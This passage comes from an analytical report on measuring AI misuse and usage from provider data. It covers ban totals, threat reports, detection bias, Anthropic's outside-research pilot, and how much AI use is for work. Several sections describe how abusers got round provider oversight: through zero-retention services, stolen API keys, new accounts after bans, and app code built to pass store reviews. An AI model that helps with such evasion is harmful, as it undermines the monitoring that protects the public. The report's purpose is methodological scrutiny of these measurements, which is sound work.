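Criminologists have the same problem with police records. If police give more breath tests, they record more drink-driving, even if drink-driving hasn't increased. In 2014, inspectors found that police in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Police forces improved their recording, and recorded violence rose steeply over the next few years, but the national crime survey showed no such rise. The survey asks a random sample of people whether they have been victims, so its results don't depend on police effort. Providers' publications on misuse are closer to the police records, because the number of cases they report depends partly on how hard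 the provider looks.

### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and from three editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Child-safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 |
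| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of users alongside these figures, so readers can't calculate a ban rate. Until mid-2025, its description of the bans mentioned only the Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses. The description now also mentions breaches of the terms of service and the use of Claude from unsupported countries, so the total may include a ban on someone in Moscow who used a VPN to get help with ordinary code.

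The new description predates the big jump in 2026, so it can't explain the jump by itself. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic banned more accounts that resellers had opened in bulk, but Anthropic doesn't break down the total. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from 3% to 11%, which suggests that more of the bans were mistakes.

The child-safety figures are somewhat easier to interpret. Most of Anthropic's reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children come from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Anthropic relied on hash matching alone in early 2025 and later added classifiers for new images. In the first half of 2026, hash matching still produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, so the classifiers explain little of the rise. But the list of known images may have grown, people may have uploaded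 more files, and Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

### The threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports, which describe selected investigations. Counting the cases in these reports is a poor way to measure a trend. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases from three months, including scams, spying and propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two, but only because it deals with a single kind of propaganda.

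OpenAI's account suggests that it is catching a growing share of misuse. It wrote in June 2025 that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI calling AI a "force multiplier" for its investigators. In the October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting people who seemed to use several companies' models.

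Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says that AI is playing a more autonomous role in cyberattacks and that lone individuals can now run attacks that once required a skilled team. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and a series of reports on such cases will tend to show abuse becoming more advanced even if typical abuse stays the same.

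Google's reports all describe attackers using AI, but their wording doesn't escalate steadily. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive. The February 2026 edition was milder, describing productivity gains as attackers increasingly integrated AI into their work, while the May 2026 edition referred to "industrial-scale" use. Google also found that AI had produced no breakthrough in propaganda, so its evidence doesn't point to one trend for all misuse.

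*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to measuring a trend. It scores 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score combines the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

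These accounts were a subset of the banned ones, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what their users had done. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If the mix of abusers hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to find and select the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is a big change for one year, so part of the rise is probably real. But more thorough investigations could also have raised the scores by finding more evidence of harm. Guru and colleagues also conclude that more people are using AI for cyberattacks, which can't be inferred from these percentages.

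| Source | What it counts | Denominator | How cases came to light | Trend the provider asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threat reports | Case studies | None | Mainly its own investigations | More abusers combine several models |
| Anthropic's threat reports | Case studies | None | Detection tools, investigations, tips and public sources | Attacks are more autonomous and need less skill |
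| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | The chosen accounts, not all users | Automated safeguards and investigations | A larger share of abusers are high-risk |
| Google's threat reports | Case studies | None | Investigations of break-ins, activity on Gemini and other research | AI use has moved from experiments to industrial scale |
| Anthropic's ban totals | Banned accounts | None | Automated detection and monitoring | None |

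### A radio station in Bangui

One of Anthropic's cases shows how much a provider may need evidence from outside its logs. A Russian speaker in Bangui, Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. Anthropic rated this the most far-reaching of several propaganda operations in its September report.

In the conversations, the user told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into news stories and to remove signs that an AI had written them. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, wrote criteria for scoring staff, and recommended whom to keep or fire. The user also produced forged government documents. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them, Claude refused.

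But Anthropic started looking only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project also independently confirmed who was involved, and had published evidence that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic also couldn't tell from the logs how far the material spread, so it based its rating on the station's daily broadcasts and on copies that appeared on Telegram and in local news outlets. That evidence shows that the material was available, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

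The case counts towards 2026 because that is when Anthropic reported it. If nobody had sent the tip, the same activity might have added nothing to the total. Anthropic found seven of the report's nine influence operations itself and learned of the other two from outside tips, one of them from OpenAI. More cooperation between companies and investigators would therefore raise the count even if the amount of propaganda stayed the same.

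Sometimes the logs contain little of the propaganda itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group in OpenAI's October report mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. The group ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by employees who didn't know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The internal reports are useful evidence of the group's aims, but people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate their success.

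### Misuse that a provider can't see

No provider has logs of the open-weight models that people run on their own computers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese military researcher built targeting software with Claude and connected it to a model running on an internal network. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the researcher could presumably have continued with the other model.

Logs also leave out the conversations of customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude through a zero-retention service, which hid the content of their conversations. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts. It banned those accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the virologists could still reach Claude through zero-retention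 services. The platform also used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

People who return after a ban can inflate the number of bans. An operator of fake news in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, so one person could have added 29 bans to the total. Suppose 100 abusers each open a new account whenever they lose one. If the provider bans them once a month, it records 600 bans in six months. If it bans them once a week, it records 2,600 in the same period, although the number of abusers hasn't changed.

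Stronger measures against misuse can lower ban totals without reducing misuse. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned scammers based in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. Scammers who can't register don't appear in OpenAI's later ban totals, even if they continue with another company's chatbot.

Stolen access makes abusers harder to count. Anthropic describes a hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using API keys, the codes that let a program use Claude, stolen from customers. The hacker's traffic therefore appeared to come from legitimate customers.

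Investigators can find some of this misuse by examining attacks instead of chatbot logs. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had a program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes the criminals used AI to develop it, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think they used Gemini, so a search of Gemini's logs would probably have missed the case.

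### How to measure a trend

The most direct way to judge whether misuse is increasing is to score a random sample of conversations every month with the same classifier, keeping its model, instructions and threshold fixed. The provider would also sample the same products each time. Changes in the amount of traffic or the number of investigators would then not directly affect the result.

When misuse is rare, using the same classifier throughout isn't enough to tell whether misuse is increasing. In the previous section's example, a classifier produced 5,095 flags in a million conversations, but only 95 were correct. If the true rate doubled, correct flags would rise to 190, but the total would rise by less than 2%, to 5,189. Staff therefore need to check the flags, or a random sample of them, by the same standard each month. A million conversations would then be enough to detect a doubling,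 but a 10% rise would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Classifiers also go out of date as abusers change their wording. When a provider replaces one, it needs to rescore old samples or run the old and new versions together for a while.

Definitions and time periods also need to stay the same. Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons development in 2026, so its next report may contain more weapons cases for that reason alone. Its figures on rival companies that secretly collected Claude's answers cover different periods. It attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek. If Moonshot's figure covers the full three months, DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times as high.

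In one search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biology research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If Anthropic repeated this search every few months with the same criteria, readers could see whether the number of worrying projects was changing.

Providers should also publish rates per user, with error ranges. Suppose a provider confirms 30 abusers in a random sample of 200,000 users one year and 40 in a sample of the same size the next. The rate rises from 15 to 20 per 100,000, but the plausible ranges are roughly 10–21 and 14–27, so the apparent rise of a third could easily be due to chance. To calculate rates per user, the provider would also have to do its best to link accounts that belong to the same person.

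Data from victims and the police can help estimate the share of misuse that a provider catches. Suppose police trace 50 scams to a provider's users, and the provider had already flagged 20 of them. That suggests it catches about 40% of such cases. If police trace 100 scams the next year and the provider had already flagged 55, the estimated share is 55%. Dividing the detections in the first example by these shares gives 10,000 and 15,000 cases. Dividing those totals by traffic gives the same true rate of misuse in both years.

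With only 50 scams, however, the share caught in the first year could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, which would put the total between about 7,400 and 14,500. The scams that police trace also aren't typical, because somebody noticed the loss and investigators found the account. Victims usually don't know which chatbot a scammer used, and victims of propaganda may not know they were deceived. Police data would therefore work better for fraud and break-ins than for influence operations.

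### Why single cases still matter

A well-documented case shows that a form of misuse exists, even if nobody knows how common it is. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026, it had found criminals, political hackers and spies using the same approach. Because these cases were selected, they don't show how fast the approach spread. But companies that waited for a reliable estimate of how common such attacks were would have lost ten months in which they could have improved their defences.

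Studying a case can also reveal a scheme that isn't apparent from individual conversations. An app studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps while telling customers that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and the apps contained code to get them through app-store reviews. Anthropic gave the details to Apple and Google, which could then look for similar apps without knowing how many there were.

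The more a response to misuse would burden people, the more evidence it needs. One case is enough reason for Apple to check apps for hidden code. But a law requiring every chatbot user to prove their identity would affect millions of innocent people, so legislators would need much better evidence of how common the abuse is and whether it is growing.

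## Outside checks on providers' results

Readers must trust much of a provider's usage study, because the company chooses the questions, runs the classifier and decides which totals to publish, and nobody outside the company can read the conversations. The company also has an interest in the results. If it sells AI to employers, it benefits from evidence that its product saves time, but not from evidence that the product puts people out of work. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on these company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

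### What outsiders can recalculate

Several providers publish their totals as data files, so other researchers can at least redo the last steps of the analysis.

| Release | What it contains | What outsiders can recalculate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Share of use for each O\*NET task, with collaboration patterns | An occupation's coverage with a higher threshold or with time weights |
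| Microsoft's scores | Results for each work activity and occupation | Occupation rankings with different weights |
| OpenAI Signals | Shares of messages by topic, country and work activity | Trends and comparisons between countries |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Titles and sizes of clusters, with cross-tabulations | Percentages with a different denominator |

Tomlinson and colleagues can't release the Copilot conversations for legal and privacy reasons, but their results for individual activities are public. Someone who distrusts the completion label could therefore leave it out of the applicability score and see whether translators still rank near the top. A researcher using the Economic Index data could raise the minimum from 15 conversations per task to 200 but couldn't lower it, because Anthropic doesn't publish the rarer tasks.

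The releases have also been hard to compare. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic reported its results for individual tasks, Microsoft for intermediate work activities, and OpenAI's first study for the broadest activities only. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 intermediate activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can now compare ChatGPT and Copilot activity by activity, although the two companies assign activities differently.

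Nobody can check from these files whether a conversation was labeled correctly, so if a classifier mislabeled homework as teaching, every recalculation would repeat the error.

### The terms of Anthropic's pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use its logs to answer their own questions. It believes no AI company had done this before for public, independent studies. It chose Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. All three had existing relationships with the company, and METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models.

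Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so that Clio could use them. The groups then tried the questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text, and could revise the questions once. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on conversations from April and May 2026. It checked every cluster description before giving the results to the researchers, who never saw these conversations themselves. They had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up.

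| Group | Sample | Clusters altered or withheld | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The Oxford figures leave out the facet that Anthropic withdrew in full because of its wording. Changes this small could hardly affect a finding about half of all conversations. They matter more for research on misuse, because Anthropic withheld descriptions of how people got around its safeguards, which would be the main evidence for a study of that subject.

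The contracts limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections to how the write-ups described Clio's method, but that it had no influence over the conclusions. These terms are good for the researchers, though "research accuracy" could justify many objections if the two sides disagreed. Anthropic also had the final say on which data to share.

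The trial on WildChat was the weakest part of the design. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks, but Anthropic says outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was a poor substitute because its conversations are old, and more casual and creative than Claude traffic. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates the original transcripts to between April 2023 and May 2024 and reports that most were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A question that works on those conversations may fail on longer ones with a much more capable model. Claude users could provide a better test set by donating their conversations.

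### Stanford's results

Shao and colleagues published Stanford's finished paper in November. They had Claude rate the stakes of each task by whether the result could be undone, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. The most quoted result is that 56% of tasks were at least "consequential", a category that includes carefully worded client emails as well as budget forecasts. High-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, made up 12% of all tasks and about 24% of those in legal and financial guidance, where they were most common.

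Anthropic's announcement described the 56% figure as "over half of Claude conversations", but that figure excludes the 34% of conversations in which Claude found no task to rate, such as casual chat and simple questions. The share of all conversations is therefore 0.56 × 0.66, or about 37%. The paper's figures for high-stakes tasks support this reading. Such tasks would make up 0.12 × 0.66, or 7.9%, of all conversations, and the result from a separate question used to identify them was 7.8%.

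The paper's abstract contains a similar mistake. It gives the share of conversations in which Claude taught the user something as 67%, but that counts only the 175,000 conversations in which the user seemed to want to learn. Claude taught the user something in 117,544 of those, which is 47% of all 249,834 conversations. Readers can correct both figures because the researchers published their counts and the wording of their questions.

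The study also provides an outside comparison for Anthropic's automation rate. Shao and colleagues used a scale of human control and counted its two lowest levels, where the AI works alone or with minimal human input, as automation. They found automation in 18.2% of conversations. In another 72%, the person led and the AI assisted. In February, Anthropic had labelled 44% of Claude.ai conversations as automation, more than twice the share Shao and colleagues found.

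People's behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, and the two questions classify requests differently. Anthropic asks whether the user handed over the task, so a request to reformat a list of citations is automation. On the Stanford scale, the same request could count as the person leading, because the user decided what to do and how. Both percentages depend on these definitions, so neither is simply the share of work that AI does by itself.

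Some results were unflattering to Anthropic, which is modest evidence that the researchers were free to publish what they found. Something slowed the user down in 49.7% of conversations. In 8.3% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, the cause was a hallucination, meaning that Claude had made something up. The true hallucination rate could be higher, since Claude did the labelling and may not recognise its own hallucinations. The 49.7% is probably less serious than it sounds, because it includes cases where Claude had to ask about a vague request.

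The researchers couldn't check any of these labels against Claude conversations. Besides the ten WildChat conversations per question described earlier, they ran the questions on 10,000 more and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the categories. The measure is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common, and the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80. The questions therefore separate conversations into groups, but a high score doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a program that picked labels at random would score 1. The study's questions and conclusions are independent, but it still relies on Anthropic's model for every label.

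### METR's and Oxford's early results

Anthropic's page still listed the other two papers as unfinished in early December 2026. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Anthropic drew the sample from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage before and after. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time than older ones.

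The estimate depends on Claude's guess at how long each task would have taken without AI. Anthropic had used such guesses in its study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR had also tried the approach in February, in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. For the pilot, METR compared Claude's guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found they were correlated.

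As with the time estimates in the Economic Index, a correlation doesn't show that Claude's guesses are the right size. Suppose three tasks took developers one, two and four hours, and Claude guesses two, four and eight. The guesses correlate perfectly with the real times but are twice as long. If people finish the tasks with AI in half an hour, one hour and two hours, they are twice as fast, but the speedup calculated from Claude's guesses would be fourfold.

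METR's comparison between models could still be correct despite this error. If Claude's estimates were always double the true speed-up, true speed-ups of 1.5 for the old model and 2 for the new one would become 3 and 4, and the new model's would still be a third larger. This holds only if Claude overestimates by the same factor for both models' tasks, which is doubtful if people give the newer model harder work.

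The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where Claude refused or disagreed. It isn't clear which caused which, since cheerful users may also get warmer replies. The same model also rated both sides of each conversation, so it could have rated both higher when the conversation seemed friendly overall.

### Data from outside the companies

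Researchers can bypass the provider by asking users for their conversations. The largest such project in these sources is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of Americans between July 2025 and June 2026. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 paid volunteers who shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories. The researchers divided long sessions into about 395,000 shorter conversations, each on one topic, which makes it less likely that a single label covers several topics.

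Donated histories have a major advantage over a provider's logs because researchers can ask the donors questions. Donors could say which of their conversations were for work, and researchers could use the answers to test a classifier like OpenAI's. The main weakness is that donors may not be representative of users in general. Someone who discusses confidential contracts or an affair with a chatbot is less likely to hand over the transcripts, even for money.

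Public collections have different gaps. ShareChat consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 in the version it examined, including 94,086 from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. People presumably share funny, impressive or badly wrong answers more often than ordinary spreadsheet edits. Reuel's own project, the AI Observatory, combines seven collections that people had agreed to contribute to. Guo gives the total as 24,521 conversations with 52 models, an average of about 470 per model over three years. That is enough to notice large differences between popular models, but not to check how often people use Claude for a particular job task.

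Web traffic data can show whether a provider's users are typical. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses data from the company Similarweb to compare use across countries and demographic groups. Traffic data covers many providers but doesn't include what people typed.

### How much use is for work?

Surveys of the general population include people who use any company's AI, or none. The Real-Time Population Survey, a representative survey of working-age Americans, found in August 2024 that 39% used generative AI. About 24% of workers had used it for work in the previous week. If three quarters of the sample had jobs, those workers were about 18% of everyone surveyed, or 46% of the people who used AI.

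That is close to the 47% of ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classed as work in June 2024, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the first figure counts people and the second counts messages. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the work share has since fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% in OpenAI's Signals data. Signals may start above the earlier study's 47% because it gives long conversations more weight.

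| Source | What it counts | Share for work |
|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, August 2024 | People who use AI | About 46% in the previous week |
| Chatterji and colleagues, June 2024 | ChatGPT messages | 47% |
| Appel and colleagues, November 2025 | Claude.ai conversations | 46% |
| OpenAI Signals, as reported by Rijo | ChatGPT messages | 32.2% |
| Rutgers University, 2025–2026 | ChatGPT conversations mainly about work | Under 10.2% |

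Such figures can differ even when all of them are correct, as an invented group of 100 chatbot users shows. Each week, 50 of them send 20 work messages each (1,000 in total), and 80 send 15 private messages each (1,200 in total). A survey would find that 50% of users use the chatbot for work, while a log of every message would show that 45% of messages (1,000 of 2,200) are for work. If 600 of the work messages go through employers' accounts, which consumer studies exclude, the work share of the remaining messages falls to 25% (400 of 1,600).

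If private messages then double, the share in the consumer log falls to 400 / 2,800, or 14%, although nobody has stopped using the chatbot for work. The survey would still give 50%. The decline in OpenAI's figures is therefore compatible with steady or growing use at work.

Rutgers has the lowest figure mainly because its classifier picks one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28 that includes work. A nurse's question about a drug would probably count as health, and a teacher's lesson plan as education, while both would count as work under OpenAI's yes-or-no question. Even within the Rutgers data, health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations but appears in 22% when a separate classifier checks every conversation for it and includes emotional support.

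Surveys also have errors, because people forget short requests, may not notice AI inside other software, and sometimes hide their use from employers. A representative survey is still the better source for the number of workers who use AI, because it includes people on business accounts and people who use no AI at all. Logs are better for studying what those workers ask it.

### What a study should disclose

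To judge a study of chatbot logs, a reader needs to know:

- **Sample:** which products, plans, countries and dates it covers, and how much traffic each exclusion removed.
- **Denominators:** what each percentage is a share of, including how many conversations a question didn't apply to.
- **Questions:** the exact prompts, the labelling model and any changes to either. Shao and colleagues' paper gives the range of three scales as 1 to 6 in one section and 1 to 5 in another, and the printed prompts confirm that it was 1 to 6.
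- **Errors:** how often the labels were wrong in a random sample of similar conversations that the researchers hadn't used to improve the prompts.
- **Suppression:** the minimum group size, and the share of conversations that the provider removed, merged or edited.
- **Control:** who chose the questions and paid for the work, what the provider could change, and which results it decided not to publish.
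- **Counts:** the underlying numbers for every published percentage, in a file that others can download.
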